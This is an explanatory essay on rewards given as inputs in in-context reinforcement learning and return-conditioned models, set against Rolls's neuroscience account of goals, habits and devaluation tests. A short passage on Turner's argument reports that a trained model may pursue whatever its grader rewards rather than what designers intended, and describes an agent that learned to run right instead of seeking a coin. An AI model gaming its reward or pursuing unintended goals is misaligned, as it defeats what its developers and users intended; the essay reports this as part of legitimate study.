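# Rewards presented as inputs in in-context reinforcement learning and return-conditioned models

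## How does a reward reach a learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses numerical scores, called rewards, to improve its choices. A chess program might earn +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a robot that tidies an office might earn +1 for each empty can it picks up. A reward rates the action the system took but doesn't identify the best action, so the system has to try several and compare the results.

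Such a score can affect a neural network in two ways. A training program can use the score to alter the network, as in textbook reinforcement learning, and the network itself doesn't need to receive it. Alternatively, the score can be part of the network's input while the network stays unchanged. This second practice is newer. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) trace it to work from 2016 and describe rapid growth after 2023, when the name "in-context reinforcement learning" appeared.

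### Policies, returns and trajectories

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), starts from an agent and an environment that interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later the environment produces a reward, which is always a single number, and a new state. The record of this exchange is a trajectory:

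S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

S stands for a state, A for an action and R for a reward, and the subscript gives the time step. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games of chess or trips through a maze, and one trajectory then covers one episode. The system often receives only part of the state, such as a camera image of a room that doesn't show what is in the cupboards, so "observation" is the safer word for its input.

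A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy. The network's weights are adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine its output for each input. The notation π(a | s, θ) means the probability of action a in situation s when the weights have the values θ. If θ changes, the same situation can lead to a different action.

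Since an action can pay off long after it happens, learning methods usually aim at the return, the sum of the rewards from some point onward, and not at the next reward alone. Later rewards may count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If an episode brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the return from its start is 1 without discounting (γ = 1), 0.81 with γ = 0.9, and 0 with γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still defines the control problem for newcomers as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted return.

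In this literature, "the agent receives the reward" can be ambiguous. Sutton and Barto use "agent" to mean the learner and the decision maker together, but in a modern system these are separate pieces of software. A network selects actions, and training code changes the network's weights. The phrase is true as soon as the training code receives the reward, even if the network doesn't. The equations help show whether the network receives it too.

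### The reward in the weight update

The simplest method for improving a policy directly is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In the notation above, the update after an action Aₜ is:

θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

The last factor, a gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable in that situation. The return Gₜ scales the step, so a larger positive return moves the weights further in that direction, and a negative return moves them the opposite way. The learning rate α is a small constant that keeps each step small. Because the gradient is that of a logarithm, it includes a division by the action's probability, which compensates for frequent actions getting more updates than rare ones.

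In this equation, the policy π takes the observation Sₜ and the weights θ as arguments, but not the return, which the training code uses to update the weights. In the textbook's version of the algorithm, the network acts for a whole episode while the program stores the trajectory. The program then goes back through the stored steps, computes the return from each one and adjusts the weights. The weights stay constant during the episode, so a reward at the third step cannot affect the action at the fourth unless it leaves some trace in the observation.

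Such traces do occur. For example, a video game may display its score on the screen, so a network that receives the screen image also receives the score. REINFORCE works whether or not this happens, so the network may receive the reward but doesn't need to. In Williams's description, each unit computes its output from its weights and input pattern, and uses a separate reinforcement signal only to change its weights. His wording can still suggest that the network receives the reward as input, because he describes the signal as going out to every unit.

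A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, makes the arithmetic small enough to follow by hand. There is nothing to observe, and the policy consists of two numbers, a preference for arm A and a preference for arm B. The soft-max formula turns them into probabilities:

P(A) = e^H(A) / (e^H(A) + e^H(B))

Both preferences start at 0, so each arm has a probability of 0.5. Suppose the program draws arm A and the machine returns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the REINFORCE update raises the preference for A by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and lowers the preference for B by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The preferences are now 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of arm A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525. A second pull of arm A with the same reward would raise it to about 0.549. If the first reward had been 0, the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

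This example has no baseline, a number that many versions of the method subtract from the reward before the update. Sutton and Barto allow any baseline that does not depend on the chosen action. If the program subtracted 2, a reward of 1 would count as −1, and the probability of arm A would fall to about 0.475. The baseline's effect cancels out when averaged over all the pulls the policy might make, leaving only a change in how noisy the learning is. For a single pull, though, the baseline can change whether a reward makes the action more or less likely. The network has no access to the baseline, which is in the training code.

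The word "reward" comes from animal psychology, and it suggests that the learner experiences the reward. In an instrumental conditioning experiment, an animal receives food it likes after a particular action, tastes the food, and comes to repeat the action more often. The bandit's policy also becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded action, but nothing corresponding to tasting has to happen.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", which is different from being the agent's goal. He predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The mechanism supports the distinction better than the prediction, because a network's inputs do not determine what it learns to pursue. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment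 blog, a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended, a possibility that Turner's prediction downplays. The post also describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward, although every update had depended on the reward.

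### The same event in the context

Now keep the weights fixed and let the pull of arm A leave a line in the network's input instead: "arm A, reward 1". Everything that a network can read when it produces its next action or word is its context. For a language model this is the text so far, up to some maximum length; for a game-playing network it may be a list of earlier observations, actions and rewards. Song and colleagues write the policy in this setting as conditioned on the state and the context together:

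Aₜ ~ π(· | Sₜ, Cₜ, θ*)

The symbol ~ means that the program draws the action at random with the probabilities on the right, Cₜ is the context at step t, and θ* is the set of weights after earlier training. Since θ* does not change between actions, any difference in behaviour in the same state must come from Cₜ or from the random draw.

In the weight-update example, the update rule and the learning rate determined the new probability of arm A, 0.525. When the line "arm A, reward 1" is an input instead, its effect on that probability depends on the function that the fixed weights compute. Take a toy network whose preference for each arm is k times the sum of the rewards that the context records for that arm, where k is one of its weights. If the context contains only that line and k = 2, the probability of arm A is 1 / (1 + e^−2), about 0.88. With k = 0 it stays at 0.5, because the reward has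 no effect on the preferences. With k = −2 it drops to about 0.12, so the network usually avoids the arm that was just rewarded.

In plain REINFORCE, a positive return makes the action that preceded it more likely because the update multiplies the gradient of that action's log-probability by the return. A reward given as input, however, is a number like any other, and it makes the preceding action more likely only if earlier training produced weights that have this effect.

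The two kinds of influence also differ in how long they last. Deleting the line from the context returns the toy network's probability to exactly 0.5. After the weight update, the probability stays at 0.525 even when every record of the pull is gone, and it takes another update to change it.

In-context learning happens when examples in a network's context change its behaviour without changing its weights. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with an English word alone, a language model tends to continue with the French for it. Those examples contain the right answers. In-context reinforcement learning is harder in one respect, because the context records what the system tried and how well each attempt scored, and may not contain the right answer at all. The term covers improvement at a task from rewards recorded in the context, again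 with fixed weights. The toy network with k = −2 does not qualify, because it responds to its rewards but gets worse.

A training reward is a reward that a program uses only to compute weight changes. An input reward is a reward, or a target for future reward, that the network receives as part of its input when it acts. A single reward from the bandit can serve both purposes if the program writes it into the context for the next action and later uses it to update the weights.

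In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx draws a related contrast between two models of value. In the standard formalism, the reward "teaches and is the target". In the proposed alternative, a hidden parameter determines what has value for the agent, and reward signals are observations. An input reward could work in this second way. A network could use "arm A, reward 1" as evidence about which arm is better, much as it would use a label on the machine, without acting to obtain the number itself.

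### Three forms of input reward

Input rewards come in forms that differ in what the number refers to and in who puts it there.

The bandit's line is part of a history of past rewards. After each action, the program appends the observation, the action and the reward to the context, and it often keeps the records of earlier episodes too. Algorithm distillation, which trains a network to predict the actions in other agents' learning histories, uses this kind of context.

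A return-conditioned model takes as input a requested future reward rather than one already received. Before the model acts, an operator enters the total reward the episode is supposed to reach, and the model produces the sort of actions that went with such a total in its training data. In the decision transformer, the best-known model of this type, this input is the return-to-go, the reward to be collected in the rest of the episode. If the operator asks for 10 and the first action earns 3, the next input is 7. The operator can also ask for a low return, which would make no sense as a training reward for a system that is supposed to do well.

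Language models can receive a score written as text. Song and colleagues put a model's earlier answers in its prompt, each with a numerical score labelled "Reward", and then give it the same task again. The score may come from a fixed rule, a separately trained evaluator or the same language model judging its own answer. Like the bandit's history, the prompt contains past results, but the language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, in which words such as "reward" and "score" have their ordinary uses. The prompt also contains instructions, such as to build on the answers that scored highest. Any improvement might therefore come partly from the number, the word beside it or the instruction.

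In the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory of emotion, a reinforcer is the goal of action, something an animal acts to obtain or avoid. Is a reward closer to a reinforcer in this sense when a network receives and represents it while acting than when only the training code handles it?

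## What makes a reward a goal in Rolls's theory of emotion?

Rolls has developed his theory since 1990, largely from recordings of single neurons in monkeys and from studies of brain imaging and brain damage in humans. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines emotions as states that arise from the presentation, termination or omission of rewards and punishers, and that have particular functions. A reward is anything an animal, including a human, will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid.

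Praise or a pleasant touch can produce happiness, and the sound of a bus approaching fast can produce fear. When an expected reward fails to arrive, the animal feels frustration or anger if it can do something about it, and sadness if it can't. The end of pain brings relief. Each reward has its own set of such states, so missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a pleasant touch. Rolls can therefore account for many emotions without relying on a short list of basic ones.

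He also gives a more formal definition in terms of instrumental reinforcers, which are stimuli that change the future probability of an action when their occurrence, termination or omission depends on that action. Some reinforcers are primary, meaning they work without learning. There may be about 100 of these, each specified by different genes. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) has a table of examples that includes a sweet taste for an animal short of energy, pain, the crying of an infant (a punisher for its parents), novel stimuli and solving an intellectual problem. Other stimuli become secondary reinforcers through association with primary ones, as the sight of a food does when it regularly comes before the flavour.

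Taken alone, the formal definition would cover much of what machine learning calls reward. In the two-armed bandit, the reward depended on pulling arm A and made the network more likely to pull that arm afterwards, although only the training code received the reward. The definition leaves open what the learner has to do with a stimulus, although one could object that a number in the training code isn't a stimulus for the network. The theory also claims that reinforcers are the goals of action, and this claim could distinguish an input reward from a training reward.

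### Learning what is good, and how to get it

Emotional learning has two stages in this theory. In the first, an animal learns that one stimulus goes with another, for example that a certain fruit tastes sweet. This learning doesn't involve any action and can take a single trial. In primates it can reverse just as fast. If the fruit later tastes of salt, the animal stops reaching for it and may push it away. The first stage gives the sight of the fruit an expected value, and the resulting emotional state makes the animal want to act.

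In the second stage, which Rolls calls action–outcome learning, the animal learns which action obtains the reward. This may take much longer because the animal has to try different actions, although an action that once worked for another reward can shorten the search. Since the value belongs to the fruit and not to a movement, any action that obtains the fruit will do, such as climbing a tree or paying in a shop.

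In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, a summary of his book of that name, Rolls (2014) gives an evolutionary argument that it is simpler for genes to specify goals and leave the animal to find the actions than to specify responses directly. Genes do specify some responses, as when a chicken pecks at grain, but each one needs its own specification and fits only the circumstances in which it evolved.

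A goal also has to persist while the animal looks for a way to reach it. In his reply to commentators, *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2015) argues that this requires an intervening state inside the animal, which lasts from when it recognises a stimulus as rewarding until it completes a successful action. The state may need to last for minutes after the stimulus has gone. Freezing at a sudden threat doesn't require this state, because the stimulus can trigger the response directly.

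Rolls separates motivation from emotion by when they occur. Motivation comes before the outcome, while the animal anticipates the reward and works for it, and emotion follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. He illustrates this with a gamble in which an animal has a probability of 0.5 of receiving fruit juice worth 1. Before the result is known, the value of the motivational state is the expected value, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Afterwards, the value of the emotional state is 1 if the juice came and 0 if it did not. The division is not absolute, because an emotion can also motivate. An animal that misses an expected reward may work harder to get it.

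### Goals, habits and the devaluation test

An animal can act for a reward without having the reward as its goal. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many hundreds of times may press it just because the lever is there, which psychologists call a stimulus–response habit. Food strengthened the link between lever and press while the rat was learning, and the link now works regardless of what the food is worth. Pressing from habit and pressing to get food can look the same to an observer.

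The devaluation test distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for a food, then lowers the food's value outside the task, for instance by letting the animal eat it until it wants no more. The experimenter then returns the animal to the task and observes what it does the first time it meets the stimulus. The animal does not perform the action if the goal controls its behaviour, but is likely to perform it if the action has become a habit.

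Suppose, in Rolls's juice example, that a press brings juice with a probability of 0.5. A goal-directed animal combines what it knows about the press with the current value of juice, so when that value falls from 1 to 0, the value of pressing immediately falls from 0.5 to 0. A habit built up by past rewards may also have a strength of 0.5, but the stored number contains no information about juice, so it stays at 0.5 until further presses turn out badly and lower it.

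The animal should not be able to press and taste the unwanted food again before the test, because a habit would then also begin to weaken, and a drop in pressing would no longer distinguish goal-directed action from habit. The drop should also be specific to the food the animal has eaten. Motivation for other foods usually survives, which helps to rule out tiredness or drowsiness as the cause. An animal that had often done the task while full, and had learned then not to press, could also stop out of habit, with fullness as the stimulus. A convincing test therefore needs a change of value that the animal has not already practised.

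In Rolls's account, emotions are typically much weaker once behaviour has become a habit, and the animal can respond with few signs of emotion such as a raised heart rate. He therefore restricts his definition of emotion to states that instrumental reinforcers elicit while the reward or punisher controls the behaviour. He also excludes classical conditioning, because Pavlov's bell can produce salivation through a direct association, without the animal having to perform an action or represent a goal.

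The argument supports a conclusion about what controls an action better than one about emotion. Devaluation shows whether the value of an outcome guides an action. A habit needs no emotional state to guide it, but emotion may still be present. Someone who makes coffee every morning out of habit may still enjoy drinking it. Rolls's wording, that emotion is "typically much weaker" in habits, allows for this.

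For Rolls, a reinforcer is a goal object when its represented value currently controls the actions performed to obtain or avoid it. How hard or how long a system works for something does not establish this, because a habit may produce the same behaviour without any guidance from the reward. Rolls makes this point in reply to researchers who conclude that an animal wants a food it no longer likes when it continues to work for that food after devaluation.

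### Value in the orbitofrontal cortex and error in the dopamine system

Taste is the clearest case of the brain registering a stimulus separately from its value. In monkeys, neurons in the primary taste cortex respond to a food whether or not the animal is hungry. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, receives this information at a later stage, and its neurons' responses to a food fall to zero as the monkey eats until it is full. Rolls suggests that this separation is useful because a monkey that isn't hungry can still learn where a food is and return when it is hungry.

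In people, activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex rises with how pleasant they say a smell, flavour or touch is. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex reduces the emotions people report and makes it harder for them to respond correctly when a reward doesn't come. Some neurons there fire specifically when an expected reward does not arrive. In monkeys, these "non-reward" neurons did not respond to a cue for mildly unpleasant salt water, but other neurons did, so a missing reward and an expected punisher have separate representations.

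Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the value of stimuli and not to the animal's actions, so this region does not choose movements. The anterior cingulate cortex receives information about value and actions, and learns which actions lead to which outcomes. Rolls also requires that the systems that produce actions treat the value signals as goals. These systems must be built to increase the activity that rewarding events produce and to reduce the activity that punishers produce, so representing value is not enough on its own.

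Habits depend on a different route through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their main input region, the striatum, learns links between stimuli and responses. Dopamine neurons are thought to train it with a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward or value received and the one expected. In the juice example, if the animal expects juice with probability 0.5 and receives it, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the juice always comes, the error falls to 0, although the juice is as good as before. The error can therefore guide learning, but it cannot measure how good the juice is.

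For this reason among others, Rolls concludes that dopamine neurons do not represent reward. He also cites evidence that damage to the dopamine system leaves the liking of rewards intact. But he doubts the error account too, because many dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant, novel or alerting events, and it is unclear how a signal that reward was better than expected could help an animal learn about punishment. In his 2023 review, he therefore says only that the system is thought to supply an error signal for this rather slow kind of learning.

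### Killcross's objection

In *Reinforcement and punishment* (2000), the psychologist Simon Killcross objected that support for Rolls's theory came almost entirely from experiments in non-human primates. He suggested that Rolls might therefore have overlooked findings about how punishment and reinforcement systems relate to each other, and about what makes an action instrumental. The objection matters here because much of the research that separates goals from habits used rats.

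In later work, Rolls defends his choice of species by arguing that rodents may have no counterpart to most of the primate orbitofrontal cortex, and that in rats hunger already affects taste at the first relay in the brain, so perception and value are not cleanly separate. In the 2025 review he gives the amygdala, a structure in the temporal lobe, as a cautionary example. Rodent studies linked it to freezing and other conditioned responses, and researchers inferred that it was central to emotion, but people with amygdala damage reported little change in their emotions.

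This is a good reason not to infer human anatomy from rats. It's a weaker reply about the nature of instrumental action, because devaluation tests behaviour and requires no particular brain region. The later theory moved towards that part of the criticism. Rolls lists the distinction between goal-directed action and habit first among the topics his 2025 review develops further.

### How far the contrast carries over to machines

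Like the value signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, an input reward is available when the system acts, so a change in it can change the next action without further learning. A training reward is more like the dopamine signal. Once REINFORCE has adjusted the weights, the network produces actions from observations alone, much as a habit produces responses from stimuli. The similarity to the dopamine signal is closest when the training code subtracts the expected return as a baseline, because the remaining difference is a prediction error.

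The two pairs do not match exactly. A rat with a habit has tasted its food on every trial, and its dopamine system probably receives its inputs from the orbitofrontal cortex, so the error signal depends on a brain that evaluates rewards. A network trained with REINFORCE may never receive its reward in any form, so in this respect the training reward is further from being a goal than the reward behind a rat's habit.

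Weight updates are involved in pursuing goals as well as in habits. Brains change the connections between neurons when they learn the value of a stimulus or the result of an action, and both kinds of learning serve goals. A network whose weights were set entirely by a training reward might also compute the likely results of its actions and compare the current values of those results, but only tests of the trained network could show whether it does.

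Fast reversal of value in primates is a closer parallel to learning with fixed weights. When one of two objects stops bringing reward and the other starts, a monkey can switch after a single failure. Rolls proposes that the monkey holds the current rule in short-term memory and that this memory biases the neurons that signal value. If so, the switch would at first change the brain's activity rather than its connections, just as a new line in a network's context can change its actions without changing its weights.

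An input reward can also lack every feature of a goal. A network may use it only as a clue, as a rat might use a light to learn which lever works without pressing the lever in order to see the light. A return requested by an operator is an even stranger case, because it arrives before the action and resembles an instruction more than an outcome. Receiving a reward as input makes some of the functions of a goal possible, but experiments are needed to show whether a given network has them.

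### Five tests

Rolls's account of goals suggests five things to look for in such an experiment:

1. The system registers the reward. Something inside it differs according to whether a reward arrived, or how large it was. The primary taste cortex does this even in an animal that has eaten its fill. A network that never receives its reward, directly or through some trace in its observations, cannot.

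2. It represents the reward's value. An internal state follows how good the outcome currently is for the system, and not only what the outcome is. Finding the number 1 somewhere in a network would satisfy the first test but not this one. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the evidence is that the response to the same food changes with hunger.

3. It changes its action at once when the value changes. This is the devaluation test. The change has to come before the system has had a chance to experience the action's new result, and it should not spread to actions that produce other outcomes.

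4. It can learn arbitrary actions to obtain the reward. Rolls gives the example of a rat that can learn either to raise its tail or to lower it for a piece of food. Since the same food can support opposite movements, no fixed link between food and movement can explain the behaviour. *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that swims towards light, has only a fixed response, and he does not call the light a reward for it.

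5. It changes state when an expected reward is omitted. The state after a missing reward should differ from the state after an equally empty moment in which the system expected nothing. Otherwise it may reflect only the absence of an input. In animals the effect can outlast the event, as when frustration leads to renewed attempts to reach the goal.

Rolls himself uses devaluation and arbitrary action as criteria. The other three tests come from his description of how brains process reward. All five were meant for animals, and applying them to machines goes beyond his theory, which defines a reward as something an animal will work for and traces primary rewards to genes. Rolls contrasts brains with digital computers to explain why people usually cannot calculate the expected value of their choices. He says the brain works mainly by comparing similarities, while computers perform logical calculations.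 That contrast does not settle whether an artificial neural network could have a goal.

The first test establishes very little on its own, since even a thermometer registers temperature without using it. The third and fourth are harder to pass by accident, and each rules out some systems that would pass the other. A system could learn many different actions for a reward but continue all of them after the reward had lost its value. Another could stop one built-in response whenever a value fell, as a simple controller shuts off a heater, but be unable to learn any other way to reach the same result.

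None of the tests measures feeling. Rolls chose an operational definition of emotion, based on observable behaviour, because there is no agreed way to test for subjective states in many animals. He allows that goal-directed action might occur without conscious feeling. He suggests that conscious emotion is closely related to a further ability, to reason in several steps and correct one's own reasoning, but he describes the case for this as "a plausibility argument only".

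## How can a network with fixed weights learn from rewards it observes?

In the toy bandit network, the weight k determined how a recorded reward affected the next choice. In a working system, training has to find weights that let the network make good use of such rewards. Researchers have mainly done this by training a network to collect as much reward as it can across many different tasks, or by training it to predict the actions of other agents while those agents were learning.

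### Recurrent networks that receive their last reward

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describe recurrent neural networks trained to collect reward across tasks. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next, so an earlier input can affect a later action even though the weights stay the same.

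In RL², the network's input at each step consists of the new observation, the last action, the reward that followed it and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network plays several episodes of the same task in a row. Its hidden state carries over between these episodes and resets only when a new task begins. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all these episodes, which makes exploration worthwhile because searching a maze in one episode can bring more reward in later ones.

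Reward has two roles in these systems. Wang and colleagues gave the same number to the network as an input and to the training algorithm, which used it to change the weights. After training, they set the learning rate to zero, so rewards could affect behaviour only as inputs. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes RL² as slow learning in the weights combined with fast adaptation in the hidden state.

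Wang and colleagues trained a network on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes. In each episode, they drew new payout probabilities for the two arms and gave the network 100 pulls. They then tested it on new episodes with its weights fixed, so it had to learn which arm was better from its inputs. The network did better than two standard bandit algorithms. Upper confidence bound (UCB) favours arms with a high average payout but adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm given the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The network did slightly worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for problems of this kind. These results are averages over the five best of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well the method usually does.

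Removing only the reward from the network's inputs reduced performance to chance. The better arm varied at random between episodes, so no fixed preference learned from rewards during training could help.

Duan and colleagues found similar results on larger bandits. With ten arms and 100 pulls, their network collected an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, less than the Gittins method's 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's actions, and it performed as well as that method, so this kind of network could evidently carry out a better strategy than it had learned through reward-based training.

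They also tested it in small mazes, where the target stayed in the same place for both episodes. Successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. But the network occasionally kept searching in the second episode even though it had found the target in the first.

Wang and colleagues built an 11-armed bandit in which one target arm gave a reward of 5, nine arms gave 1, and arm 11 gave a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 from arm 11 meant that arm 2 was the target. Each episode had only five pulls. Pulling arm 11 once and then the target four times yields a total reward of 20.55 on average, whereas trying the other arms one by one until finding the target yields 11. The trained network pulled arm 11 first and then went straight to the target. A weight update based on the 0.2 alone would have made another pull of arm 11 more likely, but the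 network received the reward as an input and used it to choose a different arm.

The learned procedure can also learn at a different speed from the training algorithm. In another experiment, the payout probabilities drifted slowly in some episodes and jumped often in others. The learning rate that best fit the network's choices was higher in the episodes with frequent jumps, even though the learning rate for its weights was zero throughout the test.

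Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After long practice with many pairs, the monkeys needed to see only one outcome with a new pair to choose correctly from then on. The network had to choose between two images, one giving a reward of 1 and the other −1. With images not used in training, it chose the rewarded one from the second trial onwards, whichever it had picked first. In the best configuration, 43% of training runs reached this level.

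In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed a network that learns with fixed weights as a model of the prefrontal cortex. They have tested such networks on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to separate planning from habit. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites evidence that learning in the orbitofrontal cortex is similarly divided between connections and activity. In a task where the rewarded choice kept reversing, learning across sessions relied on changes in the connections between neurons there, while learning within a session relied on the neurons' activity.

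### Copying agents that are still learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network by copying alone. Their method has three steps.

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents, the source agents, each learn one task from scratch through weight updates. A program saves every observation, action and reward, from the clumsy first attempts to the competent last ones.

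2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from everything before it. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence by combining information from different positions in it, with weightings that depend on the content. This operation is called attention.

3. The transformer receives a new task and an empty context. It acts, the program adds the resulting observations, actions and rewards to the context, and the weights stay fixed.

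The training program minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ, θ)

The sums run over the tasks n and the time steps t. Here aₜ is the action the source agent took, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. A step adds about 0.05 to the loss if the network gives the source agent's action a probability of 0.95, and about 1.61 if it spreads its probability evenly over five actions.

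This formula doesn't favor high rewards over low ones. Rewards occur only inside h, as information that may help with the prediction. If a source agent moved left and earned nothing, the correct prediction is "left", just as it would be if the move had earned 1. Rewards did change the source agents' weights, and so their later actions. Those training rewards become input rewards for the transformer, which learns to respond to them as the source agents did. If the source agents had learned to avoid rewards, the same loss would train a network that avoids them, like the toy network with k = −2.

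The context has to cover more than one episode because a source agent improves little within a single one. A network with only the current episode in its context can predict well by continuing at the same level of skill. Over several episodes the source agent gets better, so the network has to predict the improvement to be accurate. Laskin and colleagues found the first signs of learning with a context about one episode long, and near-optimal learning with a context of two to four episodes.

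### The Dark Room task

In one of their tasks, Dark Room, an agent starts in the middle of a 9×9 grid and can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. One square is the goal. The agent observes its own position but not the goal's. It receives a reward of 1 when it is on the goal and 0 otherwise, and each episode lasts 20 steps.

Suppose the agent starts at column 5, row 5 and the goal is at column 8, row 7. The shortest route takes five moves. If the agent takes this route and then stays put, it collects a reward of 1 on the fifth step and on each of the remaining 15, for a return of 16.

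In the first episode the agent can visit at most 20 of the other 80 squares. If it finds nothing, the context contains up to 20 positions with a reward of 0, and a good learner would search elsewhere next time. Suppose it reaches the goal late in the third episode. At the start of the fourth it is back in the middle with the same observation as at the start of the first, so only the context can make the network head for the goal at column 8, row 7.

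The distilled transformer learned to do this for goals that were not in its training data. In Dark Room and its variants it reached the same final level as RL², which had trained on a billion steps of direct interaction. It also came within 13% of RL² in a three-dimensional maze where it received images instead of coordinates.

Putting rewards in the input is not enough to make a network learn from them. Laskin and colleagues tested whether the learning histories mattered by training an otherwise identical transformer only on the actions of fully trained experts. Its performance in Dark Room stayed flat or got worse. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its records contain no examples of searching. The network also has little need for the rewards during training, because the expert's earlier path already shows where the goal is.

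In a related test, each network started with its context filled with part of a source agent's history, from a stage when the agent was still making mistakes. The expert-trained network improved slightly and then leveled off. The distilled network improved until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the starting history was better.

The distilled network also needed fewer steps on a new task than the source algorithm. This was partly because the source algorithm learned from many copies of an agent running in parallel, so the history of any one copy showed more progress per step than the algorithm had made across all of them. The researchers obtained a similar gain with a single source agent by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, which shortened 2,000 episodes of learning to 200, and the network learned to improve at that faster pace. The source algorithm still reached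 a slightly higher final score, and the comparison leaves out the thousands of source histories that the network first had to be trained on.

The most direct test of a change in the rewards used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The reward was more likely to be under odd-numbered arms in 95% of cases during training, and under even-numbered arms in 95% of cases at test. After the switch, the network distilled from UCB did nearly as well as UCB itself, but RL² did worse, although it had learned well on the original distribution. One likely reason is that return determines RL²'s weights, and a built-in preference for odd arms raises the return during training. The distilled network learned by copying UCB, which has no such preference at the start of a task.

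### Does the network learn a task or recognise it?

A sceptic could argue that a network with fixed weights has already learned its tasks in training and uses the rewards only to work out which one it has been given. In Dark Room, each empty square the agent visits rules out one possible goal location, and the first reward identifies the right one. On this view, the network then produces a route it learned in training.

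A derivation by Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, appears to support this. They show that a perfectly trained distilled network would choose actions with the probabilities

P(aₜ | xₜ) = Σ_M P(M | xₜ) · P(aₜ | xₜ, M)

Here xₜ is the context so far, and M ranges over the possible tasks. P(M | xₜ) is the probability that the task is M given the context, and the last factor is the probability that the source algorithm would take the action in task M. In their interpretation, the network implicitly infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would in it.

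However, the source algorithm wasn't told the task either. If the context contains its complete history, the algorithm's next action depends on that history alone, so the last factor is the same for every M. Since the task probabilities add up to 1, the formula reduces to the source algorithm's own rule. Inferring the task matters only when the source agent had information that is missing from the context. This is common in practice, because a context may cover only the last few episodes, and an agent trained in parallel with others benefits from experience that its own history doesn't include.

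*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which makes task inference explicit. The network receives a set of recorded observations, actions and rewards from one task, plus a new situation, and learns to predict the best action there. The training program has access to the task's definition and supplies the correct action, which for a five-armed bandit is the arm with the highest average payout. The records can come from random behaviour, so the network doesn't need examples of an agent improving.

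At test time, the network starts with no records, samples each action from its own predictions, and adds the result to the context. It explores this way even though its training included no exploration. If the records imply a probability of 0.7 that arm A is best and 0.3 that arm B is, a well-trained network predicts A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so it still tries B three times in ten. Thompson sampling works on the same principle, and Lee and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) later treated their method as one case in a general theory of networks trained on an expert's actions.

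The three methods give reward different roles in training:

| Method | What the weights are trained to do | Role of reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Collect more reward over a series of episodes | Input, and basis of the weight updates |
| Algorithm distillation | Predict the source agent's next action | Input; it also shaped the source agent |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Predict the best action | Input; it also defines which action is best |

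The objection relies on too sharp a contrast between learning a task and recognising it. The bandits in these experiments have payouts that can take any value in a range, so the network cannot pick from a short list of tasks. To identify the task, it has to estimate the payouts from the rewards, as UCB does. How far the ability extends beyond the training tasks matters more.

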